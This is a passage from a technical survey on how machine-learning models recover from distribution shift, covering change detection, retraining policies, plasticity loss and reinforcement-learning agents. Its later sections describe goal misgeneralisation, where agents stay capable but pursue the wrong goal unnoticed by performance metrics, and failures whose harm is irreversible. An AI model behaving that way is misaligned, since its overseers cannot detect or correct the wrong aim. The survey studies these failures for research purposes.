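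The difference between the staircase and the real stream limits the accuracy the theorem can guarantee. The theorem requires $\varepsilon > \Lambda\Delta$, where $\Lambda$ measures how sharply the losses and the proxy's best model respond to a change in the data. It also requires $\Delta$ to be at least twice the largest change in a single step. By the paper's estimates, a change of $\Delta/2$, the largest allowed in one step, raises the excess risk by at most $\Lambda\Delta$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. A model that matched the comparator just before a sudden shift would therefore still meet the target just after it, without adapting. So the theorem is useful mainly for drift that builds up over several steps. If a stream really consists of ten stationary stretches, one can count the recovery periods directly, without the staircase.

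The theorem for gradual drift has another weakness. It assumes that the model recovers on every stair and doesn't derive this from the bound for a single shift, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. That bound requires a fixed distribution, but in gradual drift the data keep changing as the model adapts. The comparator also has to stay near the original weights, so it may become a poor standard once the data have moved far from the source.

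### What recovery time says about regret

Dynamic regret, the total excess risk over the stream, follows from learnability. If the excess risk never exceeds $M$, it is at most $\varepsilon$ at most steps and at most $M$ at the rest, so the expected regret against the same comparator satisfies

$$\text{Regret}_T \le T(\varepsilon + M\rho)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $\rho = 0.15$ and $M = 1$, the bound is 1,700 extra mistakes over 10,000 single predictions. It is crude because it assumes that the model is wrong and the comparator is right on every prediction during recovery.

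The reverse inference is much weaker. If the excess risk is never negative, an average regret of 0.02 per step implies that it can reach 0.1 on at most 20% of the steps. But those steps could all be consecutive, and learnability doesn't rule this out either, since it also limits only the share of such steps.

If $\varepsilon$ can't fall below a fixed level, this regret bound grows in proportion to $T$. Bai and colleagues, and later Baby and colleagues, prove slower growth without labels, but only for label shift.

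### Other measures of recovery time

Earlier work on recovery time mostly assumes that labels are available. *DriftSurf* (Tahmasbi, Tirthapura and colleagues, 2020) defines recovery time as the time until the model in use has learned only from data that arrived after the shift. This definition describes the training data, not the accuracy, so a model that has recovered can still be inaccurate if it has seen only a few new examples. The paper therefore sets a separate goal for the time after recovery, which is to do about as well as a learner that knew when the shift happened.

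*Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug et al., 2022) instead counts the steps until average performance returns to its level before the shift. By that measure, the hypothetical spam filter never recovers, because the new mail is harder for every filter in its class.

None of these definitions accounts for how long each step takes. A method that recovers in 50 slow steps may leave users waiting longer than one that needs 100 fast steps. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) measures delays in milliseconds and tests three situations, in which late predictions are worthless, lose value gradually or use up a fixed computing budget. The adaptation method that won most often on ImageNet-C without time limits lost 211 of 240 timed comparisons.

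### When the data can't show whether to adapt

Recovery theory assumes a proxy that points in the right direction, but an operator without labels can't measure its alignment. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, discuss Zhou and colleagues' result and ask the prior question of whether the available evidence can show that adapting is better than doing nothing.

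They analyse two classes that form bell curves centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier with its cutoff at 0. Adapting means moving the cutoff to the average of $n$ new inputs. If the new average is 1 because both classes have moved right by 1, adapting with plenty of data lowers the error from 8.0% to 2.3%. If it is 1 because 75% of inputs now belong to the right-hand class, and the classes themselves haven't moved, adapting raises the error from 2.3% to 11.9%. Someone who knows only the average can't tell these cases apart, though the full distribution of inputs would distinguish them.

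Even when the classes really have moved, adapting helps only if the shift is larger than the noise in the estimated average. Jhawar and Wang prove that the break-even shift is about $2.24/\sqrt n$ in this example, or 0.22 for 100 inputs. This is consistent with Guha Majumdar and Saha's results on images, where Tent lowered accuracy in 6 of 75 combinations of damage and severity, all mild cases in which the unadapted network was already accurate.

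Jhawar and Wang also compared five options, including Tent and no adaptation, on pairs of streams that contained the same images in a different order. The best option changed in 157 of 270 pairs from CIFAR-100-C and in 33 of 36 from DomainNet-126. A rule that ignores order must make the same choice for both streams in a pair. On CIFAR-100-C, a rule that also used changes over time fell 0.31 points short of always choosing the best option, compared with 1.17 for the best existing rule. On randomly generated streams, the existing rule did better, falling 0.21 points short compared with 0.34, so information about order helps only when order affects which option is best.

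Some goals can't be reached without labels, even when the full distribution of inputs is known. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies models that return a set of possible labels, such as "cat or dog". For every class, the set must contain the right label with a chosen probability. The paper constructs two targets with identical inputs but different labels. Any method that sets one threshold per class fails on at least one of them with probability of at least a quarter, unless it has on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labelled target examples, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.05, that is 400 labels, up to a constant factor.

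## When should a model be retrained, and does retraining keep working?

In their theory, Zhou and colleagues assume that a model starts adapting as soon as the shift happens. But many deployed models stay the same until someone replaces them, so users also wait while the operator detects the problem, gathers labels, trains a new model and releases it.

Suppose the invented spam filter receives 1,000 messages a day, and users label a random 100 of them. Spammers change their habits, and the filter's error rate rises from 5% to 20%. A good test detects this after about 66 labelled messages, or 16 hours. If retraining takes 2,000 labels from the new mail, collecting them takes 20 days. The operator then needs perhaps one day for training and three for checks and release. Over those 24 days, the old filter makes about 3,400 more mistakes than the best filter would. Fewer than 100 of these extra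 mistakes happen before the alarm, so a faster test would barely help.

After a small shift, detection takes up most of the recovery time. If the error rate rises only from 5% to 7%, even a test designed for that change needs about 2,400 labelled messages, which take 24 days to collect. By then the operator has enough labels to retrain.

### How quickly can a test detect a change?

A *cumulative-sum* test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence that the distribution has changed. Let $f_0$ be the density of the data before the change and $f_1$ the density after it. Each observation $x_n$ adds its log-likelihood ratio to a running total, which can't fall below zero:

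$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right)$$

The test raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Because the total never falls below zero, a long period of good performance can't hide a later change.

For the spam filter, each observation is whether the filter got a message right. A mistake is four times as likely after the shift, so it adds $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ to the total. A correct answer subtracts $\ln(0.95/0.80) \approx 0.17$. At the old error rate, there are 19 correct answers for each mistake, and they subtract more than the mistake adds, so the total keeps returning to zero. At the new rate there are only four, and the total rises by 0.14 per message on average. This average rise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old data:

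$$D = 0.20\,\ln\frac{0.20}{0.05} + 0.80\,\ln\frac{0.80}{0.95} \approx 0.14$$

A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, found the best possible trade-off. If false alarms are on average at least $\gamma$ observations apart, the expected delay is at least about

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{D}$$

for any test. The delay here is the average for the worst possible moment of change and the worst possible data before it. The result holds in the limit of very rare false alarms, and a CUSUM with threshold $\ln\gamma$ reaches it. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, add that Moustakides proved a stronger result in 1986: with the right threshold, CUSUM is exactly optimal for every $\gamma$.

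With one false alarm per 10,000 messages, the formula gives a delay of $9.2/0.14$, or about 66 messages. With one per million, it gives 99. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer therefore lengthens the delay by only about half. Small changes take much longer to detect, because halving a small change in the error rate roughly quadruples the delay. These figures are approximate. A threshold of $\ln\gamma$ is stricter than the false-alarm limit requires, so a lower threshold can shorten the delay.

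Operators rarely know $f_1$ in advance. A CUSUM designed for an error rate of 20% is nearly useless for detecting a rise to 7%, because its total still falls by 0.06 per message on average. Lorden showed that, for a broad family of distributions, a test can compute the total for a range of possible new distributions and use the largest. In the limit of rare false alarms, this test detects the change as quickly as one designed for the change that actually occurred.

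More informative observations also shorten the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tries to detect when a language model starts to make things up, using a signal with 33 components for each token. The estimated divergence is 3.5 per token, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens, the lower limit on the delay is about 1.3 tokens.

### Harmful and harmless changes

A CUSUM on mistakes needs labels. An operator without labels can monitor the inputs instead, but inputs can change without affecting accuracy, as when messages get longer. An alarm would then lead to unnecessary work.

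Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test whether the model's risk has risen by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$R_T(f) > R_S(f) + \varepsilon$$

Podkopaev and Ramdas compute an upper confidence limit on the source risk from held-out examples. As target labels arrive, they update a lower confidence limit on the target risk, and they raise an alarm when it exceeds the upper limit on the source risk by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Checking ordinary confidence limits after every new label would make false alarms more likely, so they use limits that hold simultaneously at all times. If the target risk stays within this tolerance, the probability of a false alarm is at most a chosen $\delta$, however long the test runs.

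In one experiment, a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits was tested on damaged ones. Of the kinds of damage tested, only shifting the digit within the image was consistently harmful at a tolerance of 10%, though it arguably looks the mildest to a person. In another experiment, a model returned a set of possible labels that should contain the right one at least 90% of the time. Only the densest of three levels of fog consistently pushed the miss rate beyond a tolerance of 5%.

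When the data keep drifting, the test monitors the *running risk*, which is the average risk over all target data so far. Low risk early on can therefore delay the alarm. If the spam filter has an error rate of 5% for the first 10,000 messages and 20% after that, its running risk doesn't reach 10% until 5,000 messages after the change.

One solution is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. This gives a weaker guarantee, that the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$ that is 20 steps, so an operator who wants an average of at least 10,000 steps has to set $\delta$ to 0.0001.

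The method also works when labels arrive late, but the alarm comes later too. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a similar test that uses only the inputs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) aims to detect harmful shifts sooner while still limiting false alarms.

### Is retraining worth its cost?

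Even a harmful shift may cost less than retraining. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put both costs on one scale. Suppose retraining costs $c$, a mistake costs $e$, and the model makes $N$ predictions per period. If $\text{err}_t$ is the error rate in period $t$ of the model then in use, $r$ retrains over $T$ periods have a total cost of

$$eN\left(\alpha\,r + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{eN}$$

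If a filter handles 10,000 messages a week, each mistake costs €1, and retraining costs €1,000, then $\alpha$ is 0.1. Retraining saves money if it lowers the error rate by 2 percentage points for more than five weeks.

If a model ages steadily, this gives a simple schedule. Let each week of age add $L$ to the error rate. Retraining every $k$ weeks adds an average weekly cost, in the same units, of

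$$\frac{\alpha}{k} + \frac{L(k-1)}{2}$$

which is lowest at $k = \sqrt{2\alpha/L}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $L = 0.01$, the best interval is about four and a half weeks. If retraining became four times as expensive, the interval would only double.

Regol and colleagues also prove that the best schedule has at most $T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$ retrains, where $L$ is now the most that one more period of recent data can change a model's error rate. This limit is loose, allowing 48 retrains in 52 weeks for the filter. A tighter limit comes from considering the effect of skipping one retrain. Skipping it saves $\alpha$ but adds at most $abL$ to the total error, where $a$ is the number of periods since the previous retrain and $b$ is the number until the next. In the best schedule, $ab$ must therefore be at least $\alpha/L$ for every retrain, which limits the number of retrains to $(T+1)\sqrt{L/\alpha}$,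 or 16 for the filter.

Real models seldom lose accuracy so steadily, so Regol and colleagues forecast the error instead. They fit a linear regression to the error rates of past models to predict, with a margin of uncertainty, how well a model trained in one period will do in another. The operator retrains if the 95th percentile of the predicted total cost is lower with retraining than without it. The table gives results for predicting whether electricity prices will rise or fall.

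| Method | Retrains ($\alpha = 0.1$) | Accuracy | Total cost | Retrains ($\alpha = 0.9$) | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift detector (ADWIN) | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 | 1.0 | 70% | 3.27 |
| Older cost-based method (CARA) | 0.3 | 66% | 2.73 | 0 | 65% | 2.78 |
| Forecasting | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 |
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 | 0 | 66% | 2.68 |

The drift detector doesn't take costs into account, so it retrains equally often whether retraining is cheap or expensive. Forecasting comes close to perfect foresight when retraining is expensive, but retrains less than half as often as it should when retraining is cheap.

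Forecasting had the lowest total cost, averaged over a range of retraining costs, on six of seven datasets and came second on flight delays. Some of the gains were tiny, but on wildlife photos its total cost was 18% below that of the next-best method.

### Fixed schedules and drift triggers

The simplest policy is to retrain at regular intervals. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compares this policy with two triggers in 3,933 simulated deployments. One trigger retrains when the error rate over the last 200 examples exceeds 27%, and the other retrains when ADWIN detects a change. In the main experiment, each stream has 10,000 examples and changes halfway through. The operator can retrain up to 5, 10 or 20 times, and each new model takes between 11 and 520 steps to train and release. During that time, the old model stays in use and no other retraining can start. The table gives accuracy after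 the change for a linear classifier that stays frozen between retrains.

| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule was clearly better than the error threshold for abrupt and gradual changes. For recurring changes, where the data alternated between two rules every 1,000 steps, the error threshold did better, but the difference could be due to chance.

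The error threshold did badly because of false alarms. With the shortest delay, it used up its whole budget before the change. The usual error rate was 23.8%, and an average over 200 examples has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a threshold of 27% is only about one standard error above normal. With a longer delay, accuracy after an abrupt change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the delay blocked many of the false alarms. ADWIN triggered too rarely and used only 30% of its budget under gradual drift. These results show that a badly tuned trigger can do worse than a schedule. They are weaker evidence about a trigger whose threshold is set from a chosen false-alarm rate, as in a CUSUM.

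A schedule can also leave some of the allowed retrains unused. Twenty retrains in 10,000 steps is one every 500 steps. If each takes 520 steps to train and release, the next is due before it is finished, so every other one has to be skipped and only about ten take place.

The choice of retraining policy hardly mattered when the classifier also learned from each new example. All three policies averaged about 77%, as did never retraining. But labels arrived immediately in these simulations, and Dasari tested only a linear classifier.

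Retraining on a fixed schedule is a good default when drift is steady and retraining takes few resources, or when the error rate is too noisy for reliable alarms. Retraining only when an alarm goes off can help more when large changes are rare and each retrain takes a lot of resources, since a schedule would then mostly replace models that didn't need replacing.

### Nine years of loans

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared policies for updating a model, using records of 1.35 million loans. They trained a default-prediction model on loans issued before 2010, then tested it on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. They set the cost of retraining at 5 units and that of recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing how the model ranks borrowers, at 1.

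| Policy | AUROC | Calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Recalibration every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Retraining every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| Drift trigger | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration made the probabilities almost as accurate as yearly retraining did, at a fifth of the cost, but it couldn't improve the ranking. The drift trigger achieved about 60% of yearly retraining's improvement in ranking with one retrain and two recalibrations. At the stated costs, these should total 7 units, but the reported total is 12. That total may include 5 units for training the original model, which would explain the difference. Either total is much lower than the cost of retraining every year.

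The trigger's results are probably too optimistic, because Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds using the same nine years they tested it on. They also emphasise that performance varied less from year to year with the trigger than with yearly retraining, but the confidence intervals for the two policies overlap almost completely.

Yearly retraining may also look better here than it would in practice. The model tested on 2015 loans was trained on loans issued from 2012 to 2014 and their outcomes. At the start of 2015, a real lender couldn't have known how most loans from late 2014 would turn out, so it would have had to wait for those outcomes or train on older loans.

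### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A new model can start from random weights or from the old model's weights. Starting from the old weights saves computation, but after many updates a network may learn less from new data than a fresh one would. Researchers call this *loss of plasticity*.

Reduced plasticity differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) attributes forgetting to updates for new tasks overwriting what the network had learned for old ones. Testing the network on old data reveals forgetting, while measuring plasticity requires training a fresh network on the same new data and comparing the two. Suppose a spam filter scores 90% on this month's mail after a hundred updates, while a fresh network scores 93%. The filter has lost 3 points to reduced plasticity. If its score on January's mail has also dropped from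 95% to 80%, it has forgotten some of what it learned. Forgetting does little harm if January's kind of spam never returns, but reduced plasticity affects every later update.

The best-known evidence comes from Dohare and colleagues (preprint 2023, *Nature* 2024). They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two ImageNet classes apart. In the preprint, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. In another experiment, a network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time and ended up less accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same images.

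Researchers have proposed several causes. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If that happens for every example, the unit's gradient is also zero, so its weights stop changing. The network's internal features can also collapse into fewer dimensions, which leaves fewer distinct features for later learning to use. A third cause is growth in the weights. In networks with normalisation layers, the direction of the weights matters rather than their length, and if they double in length, a step of the same size turns them only half as far. This lowers the *effective learning rate* even though the engineer's setting is the same. Another possible cause, mentioned in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), is that the optimiser's stored averages still reflect earlier tasks.

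One remedy, Dohare and colleagues' continual backpropagation, regularly gives a few of the least useful units new random weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the effective learning rate again can restore much of a network's early ability to learn features. The paper distinguishes networks that can no longer fit new training data from those that fit it but do worse on unseen examples. An operator who checks only training loss would miss the second problem.

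Resetting all the weights restores plasticity but erases everything the network knew. In *FIRE* (2026), language models did worse in continued pretraining after a full reset than when they kept their old weights, even if they had already lost plasticity. The paper's method moves the weights to a nearby point from which the network should learn more easily, so it keeps more of the old knowledge than a full reset does.

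Recent work suggests that loss of plasticity is less severe for some deployed models than the early experiments implied. Those experiments switched abruptly between tasks, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* finds that gradual change causes less loss. The language models that Li, Armandpour and colleagues updated on a mix of old and new pages nearly matched retrained ones, so they can't have lost much plasticity.

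Larger models still lose plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) studied GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. The larger models lost plasticity later, but the delay grew more slowly than their size. Plasticity also declined when the data distribution stayed the same, so lengthy training can be enough to cause the loss. The largest of these models is far smaller than today's leading ones, and it is uncertain how long those would keep their plasticity.

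### When predictions change the data

A model can also cause distribution shift itself, because its predictions can affect what they predict. Researchers call this *performative prediction*. If a navigation app predicts a traffic jam, drivers take other roads and the jam may never form. When this happens, each new model changes the data the next one trains on.

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study how retraining can amplify such effects. They assume that if the data move by a distance $w$, the parameters of the best model move by at most $L_a w$. They also assume that the next round of data moves by at most $\varepsilon$ times the combined change in data and parameters. One round of retraining can therefore turn a shift of $w$ into one of

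$$\varepsilon w + \varepsilon L_a w = q\,w, \qquad q = \varepsilon(1+L_a)$$

Suppose at most $m$ of the $n$ people in the training sample respond in each round. If $\mathscr{D}$ is the largest possible distance between two data points, the total shift after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{q^T-1}{q-1}\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{1/p}\mathscr{D}$$

where $p \ge 1$ depends on how one measures distance between distributions. The fraction containing $q$ is replaced by $T$ when $q = 1$. A term of the same form appears in the limit on the model's excess risk. It levels off if $q$ is below 1, grows linearly if $q$ is 1 and grows exponentially if $q$ is above 1. After ten rounds, the factor is 2 for $q = 0.5$, 10 for $q = 1$ and 113 for $q = 1.5$.

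This is growth in an upper limit, and the actual error may not grow. If 3% of people respond in each round, $p$ is 1 and $q$ is 1.5, then after eight rounds the formula allows a shift larger than $\mathscr{D}$, which is impossible, so the formula is no longer useful. The proofs also require a strongly convex loss, which rules out ordinary deep networks.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the theory with German employment records, using a model that predicts who will stay unemployed so that a job centre can offer those people training. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816 had a change in their records within 14 days. From this they calculate, with 95% confidence, that the retrained model's risk on the original population exceeds its training loss by at most 0.30. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a model that assigns 50%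 to everyone has a loss of 0.69. Almost all of the 0.30 comes from the allowance for people's responses, and only 0.01 from the limited sample size. The records don't show how many of the changes were related to predictions, so the example illustrates how to calculate the bound more than how predictions affect people.

In this theory the original model has the best guarantee, because each retraining uses the same sample of people after their data have changed further. This doesn't rule out retraining in general, since an operator who draws a new sample after each release faces a different problem, and ordinary drift may make the original model obsolete anyway.

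Retraining can also go wrong at the job centre when predictions work as intended. If the job training helps, many people whom the model rated as high-risk soon find jobs. Measured accuracy falls, and a risk monitor may raise an alarm although the programme is succeeding. A new model trained on these outcomes could rate such people as low-risk, and the centre would then stop offering them job training. To avoid this, the centre needs to estimate what would have happened without the job training, for example by assigning some places at random.

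## Is fast recovery enough for a system that acts?

A delivery robot that takes a wrong turn may enter a corridor that wasn't in its training data, where another mistake is more likely. A spam filter's mistakes, by contrast, don't affect which message arrives next. Suppose the robot errs on 1% of steps along familiar routes and stays lost after its first error. On average, it spends about 37 steps of a 100-step journey lost, while a spam filter with the same error rate misclassifies one message in 100. Retraining also can't undo some mistakes, such as a fall down a staircase.

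In reinforcement learning, a system called an *agent* learns by acting and receiving rewards. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. Each update to the policy can lead the agent into new states, so its old training data can become unrepresentative even if nothing in the world has changed.

### Five parts of an interaction that can shift

In one step of an interaction, the agent is in a state $s$, receives an observation $o$ and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a state $s'$ and returns a reward $r$. Wibowo and colleagues write the probability of the whole step as a product:

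$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

A shift can change where the agent starts, what its sensors show, how its hardware turns the policy into actions, how the environment responds, or what earns a reward.

Two of these changes can mask each other. Suppose an agent starts on the left 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. After the shift, it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera image is mirrored. The camera still shows "left" 70% of the time, so the agent can't detect the shift from the images alone. It can detect the shift by moving, because its movements now look reversed.

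Wibowo and colleagues compared the five kinds of shift in a grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles and a target. They trained three standard learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, for 250 episodes (attempts at the task), then changed one part of the interaction and continued training for 150 more. The table gives success rates averaged over five runs.

| Change after episode 250 | DQN | A2C | PPO |
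|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate before the change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| Agent starts on a different side | 48% | 81% | 62% |
| View moves by one cell in each direction | 61% | 65% | 90% |
| Coarser rounding when choosing actions | 77% | 78% | 83% |
| Obstacles start to move | 91% | 44% | 40% |
| Different rewards and penalties | 68% | 61% | 62% |

DQN recovered almost completely after the obstacles started to move, while A2C and PPO ended below 45%. PPO was still improving when the shift came, so it could end above its earlier level.

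The recovery times are harder to interpret. The target was a success rate of 90%, which is higher than A2C and PPO averaged just before the shift. PPO's mean recovery time was 87 episodes after the change of view and 84 after the obstacles started to move, although its final success rate was 90% in one case and 40% in the other. A run that never recovered counts as 150 episodes, and one that needed no recovery counts as 0. Several other means are exactly 30, 60 or 90 episodes, which would result if one, two or three of the five runs never recovered and the rest needed no recovery.

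The experiments also can't show how much performance fell immediately after a shift. Each success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so a single episode can change it by at most 2 percentage points. None of the reported immediate changes is larger than that.

### Robust to one change, helpless under another

Wibowo and colleagues also reanalysed published benchmarks in which agents couldn't learn after the shift. The table gives success rates for three methods on Adroit, a set of simulated tasks for a robot hand.

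| Method | Original scene | Colours, mild change | Colours, strong change | Camera, mild change | Camera, strong change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRL3 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 61% | 22% |
| PIE-G | 86% | 65% | 60% | 71% | 16% |
| SGQN | 89% | 62% | 32% | 73% | 51% |

The method VRL3 had the highest success rate in the original scene but failed completely when the colours changed. PIE-G performed well with new colours but lost most of its success under a strong camera change. In a driving simulator, SVEA scored about 90 in training and 98 after a mild change of weather, but only 3.3 on new road layouts.

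Wibowo and colleagues read the original scores off published training curves, so those scores are approximate. The imprecision hardly matters for a fall from 90% to 0, but SVEA's apparent gain in new weather could come from an error in the original score.

### When continued training limits the harm

A robot that fails for a hundred steps and then recovers may be acceptable if each failure does little harm. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, develops this idea in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long period is important. Operators can then keep collecting data and retraining the system, and its behaviour will change before anything irreversible happens.

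Christiano compares the system with an aligned one, which acts as people want. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of the outcome if the system chooses $y$ at step $t$ and acts as the aligned system would from then on. If $y_t$ is the system's choice and $y_t^*$ the aligned one, the total loss over $T$ decisions is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big)$$

Each term is the loss from one decision that the system really faced. Operators can therefore train on these decisions as they arise and don't have to anticipate every difficult case. If $\rho$ is the most that any single choice can matter and $k$ is the number of steps before new data can affect the system, the goal is a total loss of order

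$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt T$$

Suppose each decision can cost at most €1 and retraining takes 100 steps. Ignoring constants, the limit is €100,000 over a million decisions, or 10 cents per decision. Over 100 million decisions it is €1 million, or 1 cent per decision. A shift may cause a bad period, but the longer the deployment, the smaller the cost of that period compared with the value of the whole deployment.

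Gradient descent provably achieves this rate when the loss is convex and the comparator is fixed. Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly even though their losses aren't convex, partly because training difficulties should affect the aligned system as much as the unaligned one. But networks can lose plasticity, which could slow recovery from later shifts. If the best model keeps changing, the relevant measure is dynamic regret, which can grow in proportion to time.

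The argument also needs good feedback. People can't compute $U_t$ exactly, and the consequences of a decision may take years to appear. Christiano warns that low stakes don't make a system safe if people can't understand what it is doing. Thousands of small changes could make the situation worse without people recognising any of them as harmful, and retraining would then reinforce those changes.

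Christiano offers low stakes as a useful part of the alignment problem to solve first, and leaves catastrophes for separate work. A simple calculation shows why that separation matters. Suppose a system goes through ten shifts and takes 100 bad steps after each, and every bad step has a 0.1% chance of causing irreversible harm. The probability of at least one such harm is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

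| Bad steps after each shift | Chance of at least one irreversible harm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 63% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 1% |

Recovering twice as fast still leaves a 39% chance of disaster. To reduce it to 1%, the system has to recover after a single bad step, or each bad step has to become 100 times less dangerous. The second option may be easier. For example, a robot could slow down near stairs, or hand control to a person when it is in an unfamiliar building. The danger would hardly show in average performance, because only 1,000 steps in a million, or 0.1%, are bad.

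Irreversible harm also makes $\rho$ very large. If one accident is as bad as a million ordinary mistakes, the limit on the total loss becomes a million times higher and no longer guarantees anything useful.

### Competent, but with the wrong aim

An operator may not notice that the system needs to recover. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent stays capable after a shift but pursues the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a similar formal definition and notes that two goals can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

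*Institutional AI* (2026) summarises the first demonstrations, published in 2022 by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues. In one, an agent learned to reach a coin at the end of a video-game level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper-right corner of a maze, and it kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. A third agent learned to visit spheres in the right order by following a red expert. It later followed a red guide that visited them in the wrong order, despite receiving negative rewards.

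If the operator counts how many levels the agent finishes, measured performance doesn't fall and the measured recovery time is zero. Counting coins would reveal the failure at once. Measuring the intended goal is easy in a game, but harder when the goal is something like "help the customer".

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain how ordinary training can permit this. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in only 0.1% of training mazes, and the return (total reward, with later rewards counting for less) always lies between 0 and 1. The average return of an agent that always goes to the corner is then at most 0.001 below the best possible, so training that stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best may produce this agent. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of mazes after deployment, and the agent loses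 at least 0.5 each time it ignores the cheese, its average return falls at least 0.45 below the best possible. The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

The proposed remedy is to train against the worst maze instead of the average one. The *regret* $G(\pi,\theta)$ of a policy $\pi$ in a maze $\theta$ is the best possible return there minus the policy's return. Training then aims for

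$$\min_\pi\,\max_\theta\,G(\pi,\theta)$$

If an agent ignores the cheese, an adversary can raise its regret by choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere. When the agent can see the whole maze, the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy with worst-case regret of at most 0.01 loses no more than that in any maze, however rare the maze was in training. In grid experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random mazes, but they didn't always find such a policy and sometimes still trained agents to pursue the wrong goal.

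This guarantee covers only situations that the simulator can create and for which the reward is correct. For cases where training can't include any maze that separates the two goals, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest other approaches, such as having the agent ask an expert when a situation is unfamiliar.

Different beliefs can hide behind the same behaviour too. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, construct a medical system that chooses between treatments A and B. In training, A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%, so the system chooses A. The patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two causal models fit all the earlier data equally well:

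| Model inside the system | Success of A with the second drug | Success of B with the second drug |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 20% |
| Second model | 40% | 80% |

A system with the first model would keep choosing A, and one with the second would switch to B. Only 40% of the original patients had that blood pressure naturally, so the data don't show how the others would respond. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can sometimes rule out certain decisions after a shift, mainly when the new condition was already common in training. In this example, observers can't rule out either treatment.

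Reading a policy can reveal more than watching it act, though a large neural network is much harder to read than a small decision tree. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a small tree trained on a grid where the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The tree solved that grid, but its rules showed that the agent hadn't learned to find the goal in general.

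### What must a robust agent know?

Some agents might avoid the loss altogether by knowing how the world works. A doctor who knows what a new drug does can often make good decisions at once after moving to a ward where every patient takes it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that such knowledge is necessary for low regret under a large enough set of shifts. The policy of any agent that achieves this contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate *causal model*, which is a graph of which variables influence which, with probabilities that also predict the effects of outside changes.

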